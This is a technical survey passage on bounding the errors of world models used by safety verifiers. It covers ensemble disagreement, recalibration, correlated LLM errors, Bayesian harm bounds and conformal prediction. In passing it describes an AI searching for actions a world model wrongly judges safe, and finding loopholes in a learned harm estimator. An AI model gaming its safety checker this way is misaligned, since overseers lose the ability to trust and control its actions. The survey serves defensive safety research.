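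The recalibration procedure works for any model that predicts a number. It produces calibrated probabilities when given enough independent outcomes from the same distribution as the future cases. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applied recalibration to world models and found that it consistently improved planning. On a simulated running task, the recalibrated system reached state-of-the-art performance with half as much data as the leading method.

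However, recalibration can't make uncertainty values rank predictions by their likely error. In an experiment in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), uncertainty values chosen at random came out almost perfectly calibrated after Kuleshov and colleagues' procedure. Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration in rare, safety-critical cases, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns.

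The outcomes used to fit R also have to come from the conditions in which the model will be used, because R is a record of how often the bands failed in the past. If the owner of the house knocks down a wall, the networks' bands and the curve R stay the same while the errors grow. Someone would have to log temperatures in the altered house and fit R again, which might take a few weeks. Recalibrating a world model of an AI's effects on society requires the same forecasting record that the ensemble was meant to replace.

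### A band that held 4.6% of outcomes

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both ranking and size on a world model of a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter built the model with five predictors whose disagreement lowers the reward, much as in MOPO. They report success on real robots with policies learned this way in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). Singh used the released model and cut the ten 20-second recordings published with it into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps.

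The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps (two seconds), the length the method itself uses. Disagreement and error both grow as a rollout gets longer, so counting steps would also give a high correlation, but disagreement ranked the errors better than a step counter from eight steps onward.

The one-sigma band was much too narrow. Over the same 100 steps it contained only 4.6% of outcomes, and it would have had to be 31 times wider to contain the expected 68%. The required factor was 6.6 for a single step and 42 over 368 steps. Because the factor grows with the length of the rollout, no single value of λ can correct the band at every length.

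Part of the shortfall comes from the ensemble's design. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters. After each step, the software averages their predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, which keeps their differences from building up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. Singh also trained fully independent networks and rolled them out separately. An ensemble of five covered 60% of outcomes on four held-out stretches, and ensembles of three covered 48% on twenty.

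Singh then tried a correction much like recalibration, with a separate widening factor for each rollout length, fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth. For the released model, this brought coverage of the one-sigma band close to the expected 68%. But at 100 steps the two-sigma band still held only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than a bell curve allows. Those are the errors a safety check most needs to catch. Singh also tested the correction on models trained from scratch, using recordings kept out of their training. Pooled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right, but only 72 of 180 separate checks showed calibration.

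These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so it may have trained on the test recordings, and its coverage on new ones could be even lower. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much the narrow bands would hurt the robot's performance. Singh's results are compatible with the success Li, Krause and Hutter report, because a penalty based on the spread can work if the spread ranks predictions well, and they never claimed that their spread was a calibrated error margin.

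### Long rollouts and unfamiliar actions

Singh's robot model predicts physical measurements such as joint positions. Many other world models compress camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used design of this kind, which underlies the Dreamer family of learning programs. They trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors, and ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They then repeated the actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with those in the rollouts.

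When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, even though the predicted positions were still far from the simulated ones. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training, where the predictors agree. Such a model might keep predicting a normal stride for a robot that has fallen over. The models also overestimated the rewards, probably because the robot performed well in the states the rollouts drifted towards.

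Some of the fall in disagreement was to be expected, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement. But they chose the familiar starts for low disagreement, and disagreement from those starts stayed low while the error grew. The evidence for the drift itself is weaker. It consists mainly of plots of the rollouts, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding. They contrast the drift with the behavior of a model that predicts physical measurements directly, whose rollouts from unfamiliar starts became unstable while disagreement rose.

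How well disagreement tracks error depends on the actions as well as the starting state. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five predictors with the same image encoder (the network that turns images into latent states) on a simulated running task. When the actions came from a trained policy, and so resembled the training data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. With random actions it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both correlations use error in the latent state, and a small latent error can still correspond to a large physical error.

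Disagreement did better in two other families of models that Vakalis tested, with rank correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Vakalis also tried counting how far a case lay from the training data, which improved the ranking for the first family but lowered the correlations for the other two to 0.756 and 0.388. A correction that helps with one kind of model may therefore worsen the ranking for another.

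### A slippery floor

Vakalis kept the physics the same throughout the tests, but Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed it in *Nothing to Disagree About*. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and three predictors, which again share an image encoder, forecast the next latent state from the last three camera frames. They trained a separate program to read the block's position from the latent state so that they could measure errors as physical distances. They ran 200 pairs of rollouts with identical starts and actions within each pair, and changed something partway through one rollout in each pair.

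When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, so that the block slid on after a push, physical error rose to 2.79 times its original level, while ensemble disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts went off in only 2% of slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13 times its original level, when they changed the lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves.

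To find out why, they altered the predictors' input frames. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removes all evidence of how the block was moving, but it changed the predictors' error by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor. Replacing them with frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors were therefore using what the earlier frames showed, but not the block's movement between them, which is what distinguishes a slippery floor. The encoded frames did contain information about friction, since a simple classifier could often recognise the slippery floor from them. But the training data contained only one level of friction, so the predictors could fit it without learning to use the block's motion.

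Disagreement was informative under the original conditions. Its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout. Disagreement kept rising over 50 steps, whereas it shrank for Berger and colleagues, so the drift towards familiar states may occur only in certain designs. The study covers one task and three predictors, which had about 5% as much training as the published model they copied. Better training would probably change the alarm rates but would be less likely to change the explanation, because the published model made just as little use of the block's motion.

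### What the members have in common

Most of these failures have a common cause. Suppose every member of an ensemble begins with the same component h, such as an image encoder or a shared set of layers, so that member i predicts

μᵢ(s, a) = gᵢ(h(s, a)).

If h gives the same output for two situations, each member's prediction is the same for both, so the disagreement between members is also the same. The members can differ only over distinctions that h preserves and that they have learned to use. Singh's five predictors have this structure.

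Dynamics shift is a harder case because disagreement does not reveal it, even when the ensemble's members have no component in common. Disagreement depends only on the trained networks and their inputs. A pure dynamics shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so disagreement stays the same however large the errors become, and adding members would not help. For example, if other drivers learn to cut in front of autonomous cars, an ensemble that predicts their reactions from the positions and speeds of nearby cars will disagree only as much as before. Its disagreement could reflect the change only if its inputs included evidence of the new behaviour, such as a history of recent encounters, and its members had learned to use that evidence.

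In a long rollout, each member takes the model's own earlier predictions as inputs, so disagreement at step 50 reflects only differences over what would follow from the predicted state, not whether that state is correct. If the rollout has drifted into a familiar but false state, the members will probably agree. This explains Vakalis's result with random actions less well, because the actions are among the inputs. Networks with the same design and data may extrapolate in similar ways, but Vakalis does not establish a mechanism. Models built by separate teams can also make the same errors, so they may be only partly independent.

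### What disagreement can support

Disagreement is most useful where the rules of the environment stay fixed and the user needs only a ranking. Developers can use it to decide where to collect more data, and a planner can use it to find which of several plans depends on the least reliable predictions. High disagreement is also a sound reason to hold a plan back, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

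Low disagreement between models is reassuring, but it does not give a verifier the bound it needs on the error rate ε. In Khan and Šiljak's test, disagreement fell as the predictions got worse. Recalibration can turn disagreement into an error probability, but only with outcomes from the conditions in which the models will be used, and the probability then depends on those outcomes rather than on the agreement between the models.

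## Errors that all the models share, and safety bounds over many candidate models

Nobody has equations for how a society reacts to a new AI system, as engineers do for a robot's joints. A world model of such an open environment would probably rely on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text, much of it about people and institutions. Developers could ask LLMs from several companies what an action would lead to, and trust the answer more when the models agree. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same errors.

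### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Suppose M models each predict a number, such as next month's unemployment rate. Each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

(1/M²)[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M.

Averaging n independent models of the same quality would give σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

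n = M/[1 + (M − 1)ρ].

As the number of models M grows, the effective number n approaches 1/ρ from below, where ρ is the error correlation. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, the effective number is 3/2.54, or about 1.2, and adding more such models would never raise it above 1.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already treated the general problem and found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

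The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If every model overestimates by the same amount, so does the average. The formula is also little help with the case a safety check must guard against, in which all the models miss the same danger. If two models each miss it with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, they both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 1%, that is 1 in 10,000 when the models are independent, but about 1 in 180 when ρ = 0.56.

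### Error correlation between language models

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Spiro gave them 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, settled between 2019 and 2025, and defined the error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations for the three pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at 1.3, but that is actually the upper limit for any number of models with errors this correlated. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points.

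This correlation is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. If two forecasters answer every question with 50% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes are yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro's figure shows that averaging the three models gains little, but it can't separate faults the models share from uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier work, not from the same questions.

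Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, since two models that are both wrong can still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 LLMs. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which would raise agreement between people too. However, more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models shared a developer or a design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and neither company has said the models are related.

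Newer models seem no more independent of each other, at least when judging which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

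*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that independent judges of the same quality would reach. Hard questions could make even dissimilar models fail together. Difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall, though the true share could be larger because human disagreement may not capture what is hard for an LLM.

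### Choosing models for their differences

Models other than LLMs also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) examined forecasts that separate research groups sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For case numbers, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. In an evaluation of 28 models' forecasts of deaths, the combined forecast had 66% of the error of a forecast that assumed no change, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model.

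By the formula, 28 models with a correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to only 1.6 independent models. Averaging would then cut the typical error by a factor of √1.6, from 87% to about 68%, which is close to the actual result. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have cut it to about 16%. This check is rough because the correlation is for forecasts of cases, while the accuracy is for forecasts of deaths. The combined forecast was still useful, because nobody knew beforehand which model would do best. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the correlation to modelers using a small set of methods and the same surveillance data. LLM developers likewise train their models on much of the same internet data.

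One remedy is to combine models that differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 Metaculus questions to test how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They tried all 101 permitted combinations. The best one used two forecasts from an open-weight model that they had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models, so it added more to the average. These gains are small and have no error bars, and Aitchison and colleagues picked the best combination on the same questions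 they scored it on.

Combining models that make different errors also doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of models, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

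A better approach is to learn how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and fitted the weights on 160 questions whose outcomes were known. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecast had a better Brier score than any single model or simple average. This works only where there are outcomes to learn from, and even past outcomes are a poor test of LLMs, which, unlike weather models, may have read about them in training. The leading models' advantage over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% once Douven kept only questions settled after every model's training had ended.

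### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

Averaging the models' estimates can hide a disaster that only one model correctly predicts. A verifier could instead act on the highest estimate of harm from any model that the data have not made implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that this can give a bound on the true probability of harm.

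The method starts with a list of theories. Each is a complete world model that assigns a probability to any series of observations, and a probability hᵢ(x) of harm if the AI takes action x in the current situation. The system gives each theory a prior weight before seeing any data, then multiplies that weight by the probability the theory assigned to the actual observations. It rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each theory's posterior weight, wᵢ. One theory on the list is true, and its harm probability is h*(x).

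For independent data, every observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Let c be the cautious theory, the one for which wᵢhᵢ(x) is largest. After some finite number of observations,

h*(x) ≤ h_c(x)

holds from then on. The proof takes a few lines. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight, w*. Since c has the largest product, w_c·h_c(x) ≥ w*·h*(x), and since w* ≥ w_c, h_c(x) must be at least h*(x). The theorem doesn't say how many observations are enough.

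Data from an AI in use are not independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

h*(x) ≤ the largest hᵢ(x) among the theories kept,

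at every moment and for every action. This follows from a fact about Bayesian updating. When a theory is true, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory is always among those kept, and the largest value in a group can't be smaller than any one member's.

Suppose the heating controller wants to turn the boiler down on a night of −15 °C. It has three theories, which began with equal weights of 1/3. The log has since changed them:

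| Theory | Weight now | Chance of frozen pipes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house is as the builder left it | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| The attic insulation has come loose | 0.08 | 20% | 0.016 |
| A bedroom window is open | 0.02 | 60% | 0.012 |

The weighted average of the three risks is 3.7%, so a verifier with a limit of 5% would let the controller go ahead. The rule for independent data uses the loose-insulation theory, which has the largest product of weight and risk, and gives 20%. If the window is open, that estimate will be too low until further readings raise the open-window theory's weight.

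With δ = 5%, the other rule requires α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167, so we can use 0.016. All three theories pass, and the bound is 60%. If later readings reduce the weight of the open-window theory to 0.01, that theory drops out and the bound falls to 20%. There is at most a 5% chance that the true theory will ever drop out.

This second bound covers every action, so unlike an average error rate, it holds even for an AI that searches for actions the world model wrongly predicts are safe.

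### The price of caution

α depends on the true theory's prior weight, which nobody knows, so users have to guess low. With three theories this hardly matters. With a million equally weighted ones, α has to be below 0.00000005, and some theory that predicts disaster will usually still be on the list. More data help only if the theories disagree about the data. Two theories that predict the same ordinary winter but different effects of a −30 °C night keep their relative weights until such a night comes.

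Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined the average payouts, which makes 1,024 theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, and the player rarely died but won little. When α was close to 1, the rule rejected few actions, and the player often died. In between, the rule did about as well as averaging the theories. The bound held more often than the theorem guaranteed, but for large α this was mostly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low.

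In a real system, nobody could calculate the posterior weights exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them, and they list as open problems how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop the AI from finding loopholes in the network. Those loopholes would bring back the weakness that the exact bound avoids. The system also needs a definition of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it, and no data can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate. The rule for dependent data would normally keep both, which is an advantage here.

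### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when it isn't. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 70% theory, which is false. A large enough surplus of tails later reverses them. The weights swing back and forth for ever, and each theory at times has almost all the weight.

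With independent data, the weight settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth, here both of them. But closeness means predicting the data well, and a theory can do that while being wrong about harm. Suppose the fuel line of the house's boiler freezes at −15 °C, which gives the pipes a 90% chance of freezing. None of the three theories includes the fuel line. The first theory predicts the temperature perfectly on every milder night, so it keeps taking weight from the other two. Eventually both rules put the risk of frozen pipes on a −15 °C night at 1%, when it is really 90%.

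Correlated errors between LLMs make such an omission more likely. Developers might ask several LLMs to propose theories, hoping that one will include what the others omit. Nine models with independent errors would seldom all be wrong on the same question, but Kohli's nine were all wrong on one question in twenty. A theory that no model proposes has zero weight, and no amount of data can raise that weight.

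The obvious reply is to put every possible theory on the list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that weighs competing theories and gives simpler ones more prior weight, and argued that an AI that ignores uncertainty about which theory is right will be overconfident. The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), lets the theories be computer programs of any length. It still assumes that a correct one is among them, and defends this by noting that every known scientific model can be written as a program. Allowing programs of any length makes the assumption much more plausible, but it makes the correct program's prior weight tiny. If every extra bit of length halves the weight, a program of only 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, starts with a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For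 a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

The 2026 paper's main theorem instead concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that departs from the posterior in a coordinated and dangerous way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that safety here is relative to the posterior, not the real world, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. They also require every future event to follow a mechanism already at work in the past. People's reactions to a new AI might meet this requirement at the level of basic psychology, but past data may still be of little help in predicting those reactions.

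So the harm bounds are guarantees, but conditional on a premise that nobody can check in an open environment.

### Theories that are only partly specified

Another reply is to require less of each theory, so that none has to describe everything correctly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to get bounds from such partial explanations. One approach is imprecise probability, which lets a theory give a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Mathematicians call the set a credal set if it is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members.

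In the house example, a theory might say that somebody leaves a window open on between 1% and 30% of nights. The theory is right if the true frequency lies in that range. If the risk to the pipes is 60% when the window is open and 1% when it is shut, the overall risk is between 1.6% and 18.7%, and a cautious verifier assumes 18.7%. Dalrymple and colleagues take this idea to its limit when they list what people might do without giving probabilities.

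Researchers are working out how a system could learn with such theories. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies learners whose hypotheses describe only part of the environment, with an adversary choosing the rest. It compares the learner's results with the worst case that the true hypothesis allows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has agents choose the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over a set of possibilities.

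Someone still has to choose the set of candidate models. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds it from data by keeping every model that fits nearly as well as the best one. With enough data and under standard assumptions, the set contains the true model with a known probability, but only if the true model was among the original candidates. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), by contrast, describes a theory of learning that gives error bounds even when no hypothesis is exactly right. It uses a credal set inferred from past samples to represent how conditions vary, so users have to trust that new conditions will stay within that set.

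A wider set of models is a vaguer prediction, so it is more likely to contain the truth, but fewer plans pass. A theory that allowed any frequency of open windows could not be wrong about the windows, but the verifier would have to assume a 60% risk, and the theory would still omit the fuel line.

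## Conformal prediction when conditions stay the same

Conformal prediction gives a proven error bound without requiring anyone to write down the true theory. It uses the past errors of any predictor, good or bad, to work out how wide a margin the next prediction needs to contain the true outcome with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. The proof requires the next case to be of the same kind as the past ones, in a precise sense.

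### From past errors to a margin

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The user first chooses α, the share of misses to accept, and then follows four steps:

1. Train a predictor on part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take n other cases with known outcomes, the calibration cases, and give each an error score. The simplest score is the distance between the prediction and the outcome.
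3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For the next case, return every outcome whose score would be at most q. With the simplest score, this is the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the makers of the heating controller compare its forecasts with the thermometer on 19 nights that it didn't train on, and the two largest errors are 2.2 °C and 3.1 °C. For 90% coverage, (19 + 1) × 0.9 is 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 2.2 °C. If the controller proposes to turn the boiler down and forecasts 8 °C indoors, the interval runs from 5.8 to 10.2 °C. A verifier that has to keep the room above 5 °C would approve the plan. For 95% coverage, q is the 19th smallest error, 3.1 °C, so the interval starts at 4.9 °C and the verifier would block the plan. For 99% coverage, the formula gives 20, but there are only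 19 errors, so the interval includes every possible temperature and the verifier would block every plan.

This margin is equally wide on easy and hard nights. To vary it, the makers can divide each error by the ensemble's disagreement for that night. If the threshold for these ratios is 3, an ordinary night with a spread of 0.06 °C among the networks gets a margin of 0.18 °C, and a very cold night with a spread of 2 °C gets a margin of 6 °C. Conformal prediction thus sets how much margin to allow per degree of disagreement, which the disagreement alone cannot determine. The coverage holds even if disagreement is a poor guide to which nights are hard, but the margins are then wider than necessary.

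### Why the margin holds

Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed log. Temperatures from nineteen January nights followed by one April night are not exchangeable, because the warmest is much more likely to come last than in any other position.

Suppose the 19 calibration nights and the new night are exchangeable. The predictor is fixed, so their 20 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new one has the same chance, 1 in 20, of being the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The outcome falls inside the 90% interval exactly when the new score is below the 18th smallest of the old ones. That happens exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20. In general,

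P(the set contains the outcome) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Marques (2023) shows in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that this value is exact when there are no ties. Ties can only raise it. The sets also aren't much too cautious, because without ties the coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

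The proof doesn't assume that the predictor is accurate. A bad predictor has large errors and so gets wide margins. But using the calibration cases to build the predictor can break the guarantee, because a network's errors on its own training data are usually smaller than its errors on new cases. Even choosing between two finished networks by their errors on the calibration cases can break it.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tried the method on a released world model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will record next. They used 192 transitions from a real arm picking, pushing and folding things. Prediction sets with a 90% target contained 90.2% of outcomes. The agreement is unsurprising, because they drew the calibration and test cases at random from the same 192 transitions, which ensured that both came from the same distribution. The result does show that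 the margin can be set without knowing how the network works.

### An average over calibration samples

The probability of 90% covers the draw of the calibration cases as well as the draw of the new one. A user has only one calibration sample, and it may be an unlucky one. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the share of future outcomes a given threshold will cover follows the distribution

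Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)).

With 19 nights and a 90% target, the share of future nights that the threshold covers varies from sample to sample, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About one such sample in twelve gives a threshold that covers less than 80% of future nights. With 999 nights, the standard deviation is just under one point.

A more cautious user can ask for 95% confidence that the threshold covers at least 1 − α of future cases. The largest finite threshold is the largest calibration error. It covers too few cases only if all n calibration errors fall within the smallest 1 − α of possible errors, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. By the rule of three, the user needs about 3/α calibration cases to bring this probability down to 0.05.

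### An average over situations

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations, which statisticians call marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) likewise concludes that marginal coverage is not enough for reliable predictions about subgroups.

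Users would prefer conditional coverage, which means at least 95% coverage in each situation. If there are only a few possible situations, they can get it by calibrating separately for each one. But if situations vary continuously, as temperatures do, no method can provide it for every possible distribution and still give useful prediction sets.

Angelopoulos and colleagues present the following proof. It starts with an exact outdoor temperature x, specified to infinitely many decimal places, and any indoor temperature y, however absurd. It then compares our world with a second one that is the same except that, with a tiny probability ε, a case consists of x followed by y. In our world, the outdoor temperature has zero probability of being exactly x, so in the second world x is practically always followed by y. A method with conditional coverage in every world must therefore include y in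 its set for x at least 95% of the time in the second world. But samples of n cases from the two worlds differ in distribution by at most nε, so the method must include y almost as often in our world. Since ε can be as small as we like and y was arbitrary, every temperature has at least a 95% chance of being in the set for x, which makes the set's average length infinite.

The argument relies on worlds where a single temperature gives a freak result. If we assume that nearby temperatures give similar results, we can approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but the guarantee then depends on that extra assumption.

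Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is an easy way to meet it. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they are at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method that has to work for every possible group and distribution can achieve an essentially shorter average interval length.

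Better results are possible for groups that the user chooses in advance. The makers of the heating controller could calculate separate thresholds for mild, cold and very cold nights, giving each group its own 95% guarantee. They would need at least 19 calibration nights in each group. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold of any group that the case belongs to, with a small correction. This works well if the groups are simple compared with the amount of data. But if the groups are all the possible neighbourhoods of similar situations, and each situation is a list of 1,001 numbers (few for an AI model), 500 data points are not enough. A method that has to work for all exchangeable data can then do no better than the easy way. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews later work on other relaxed versions, some of which make extra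 assumptions about the scores.

### Rare catastrophes

A finite set requires ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ to be no larger than n, which means that n must be at least 1/α − 1. The need for data rises quickly as the accepted miss rate falls:

| Accepted miss rate | Outcomes for a finite set | Outcomes for 95% confidence in that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
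| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |

These are minimums. At the minimum, the largest error in the sample sets the width of every interval, so a single faulty thermometer reading among 999,999 outcomes could make every interval useless.

Accepting a higher miss rate reduces the need for data, but the prediction set can then leave out the disaster altogether. Suppose a certain kind of action causes a catastrophe one time in 10,000, and the user accepts one miss in 1,000. The set can exclude the catastrophe every time and still meet its target. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far outside the set a missed outcome lies, so a room at 4.8 °C and a burst boiler each count as one miss.

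### Plans with many steps

A plan is safe only if the predictions hold at every step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides the accepted miss rate among the steps. If each of T steps has a miss rate of at most α/T, the chance of a miss anywhere in the plan is at most α, whether or not the errors are independent. With α = 5%, each step of a 20-step plan can have a miss rate of at most 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration trajectories, and a 1,000-step plan requires at least 19,999.

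The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by the typical error size at its step, so that distant steps don't dominate, and use the largest result as the score. One threshold then covers all the steps at once. For α = 5%, 19 calibration trajectories are enough for a finite prediction set, however many steps each one has. Errors within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way, because the trajectory counts as a single case.

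Scoring whole trajectories is therefore the better choice when data are scarce, but each calibration trajectory has to be as long as the plan. A plan to let an AI run part of an economy for five years would need data from 19 comparable five-year periods to get a finite prediction set at 95% coverage, and nobody has that much data.

### Prediction sets as constraints on a planner

Suppose a driverless car must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian. The car's model predicts where the pedestrian will be two seconds from now, and calibration gives a circle of radius 1.2 metres around that point. The planner then keeps the car at least 1.7 metres from the predicted position. As long as the pedestrian is inside the circle, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues prove that a car that plans this way is safe at every step with probability at least 1 − α,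 provided the planner always finds a plan that meets the constraint.

The car can also replan at each step as new observations come in. The proof then requires only the circles for one step ahead to hold, and the planner can take more direct routes because the circles for later steps shrink as those steps get closer. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside all their circles. This was above the target because dividing the miss rate among 20 steps had made the circles larger than necessary.

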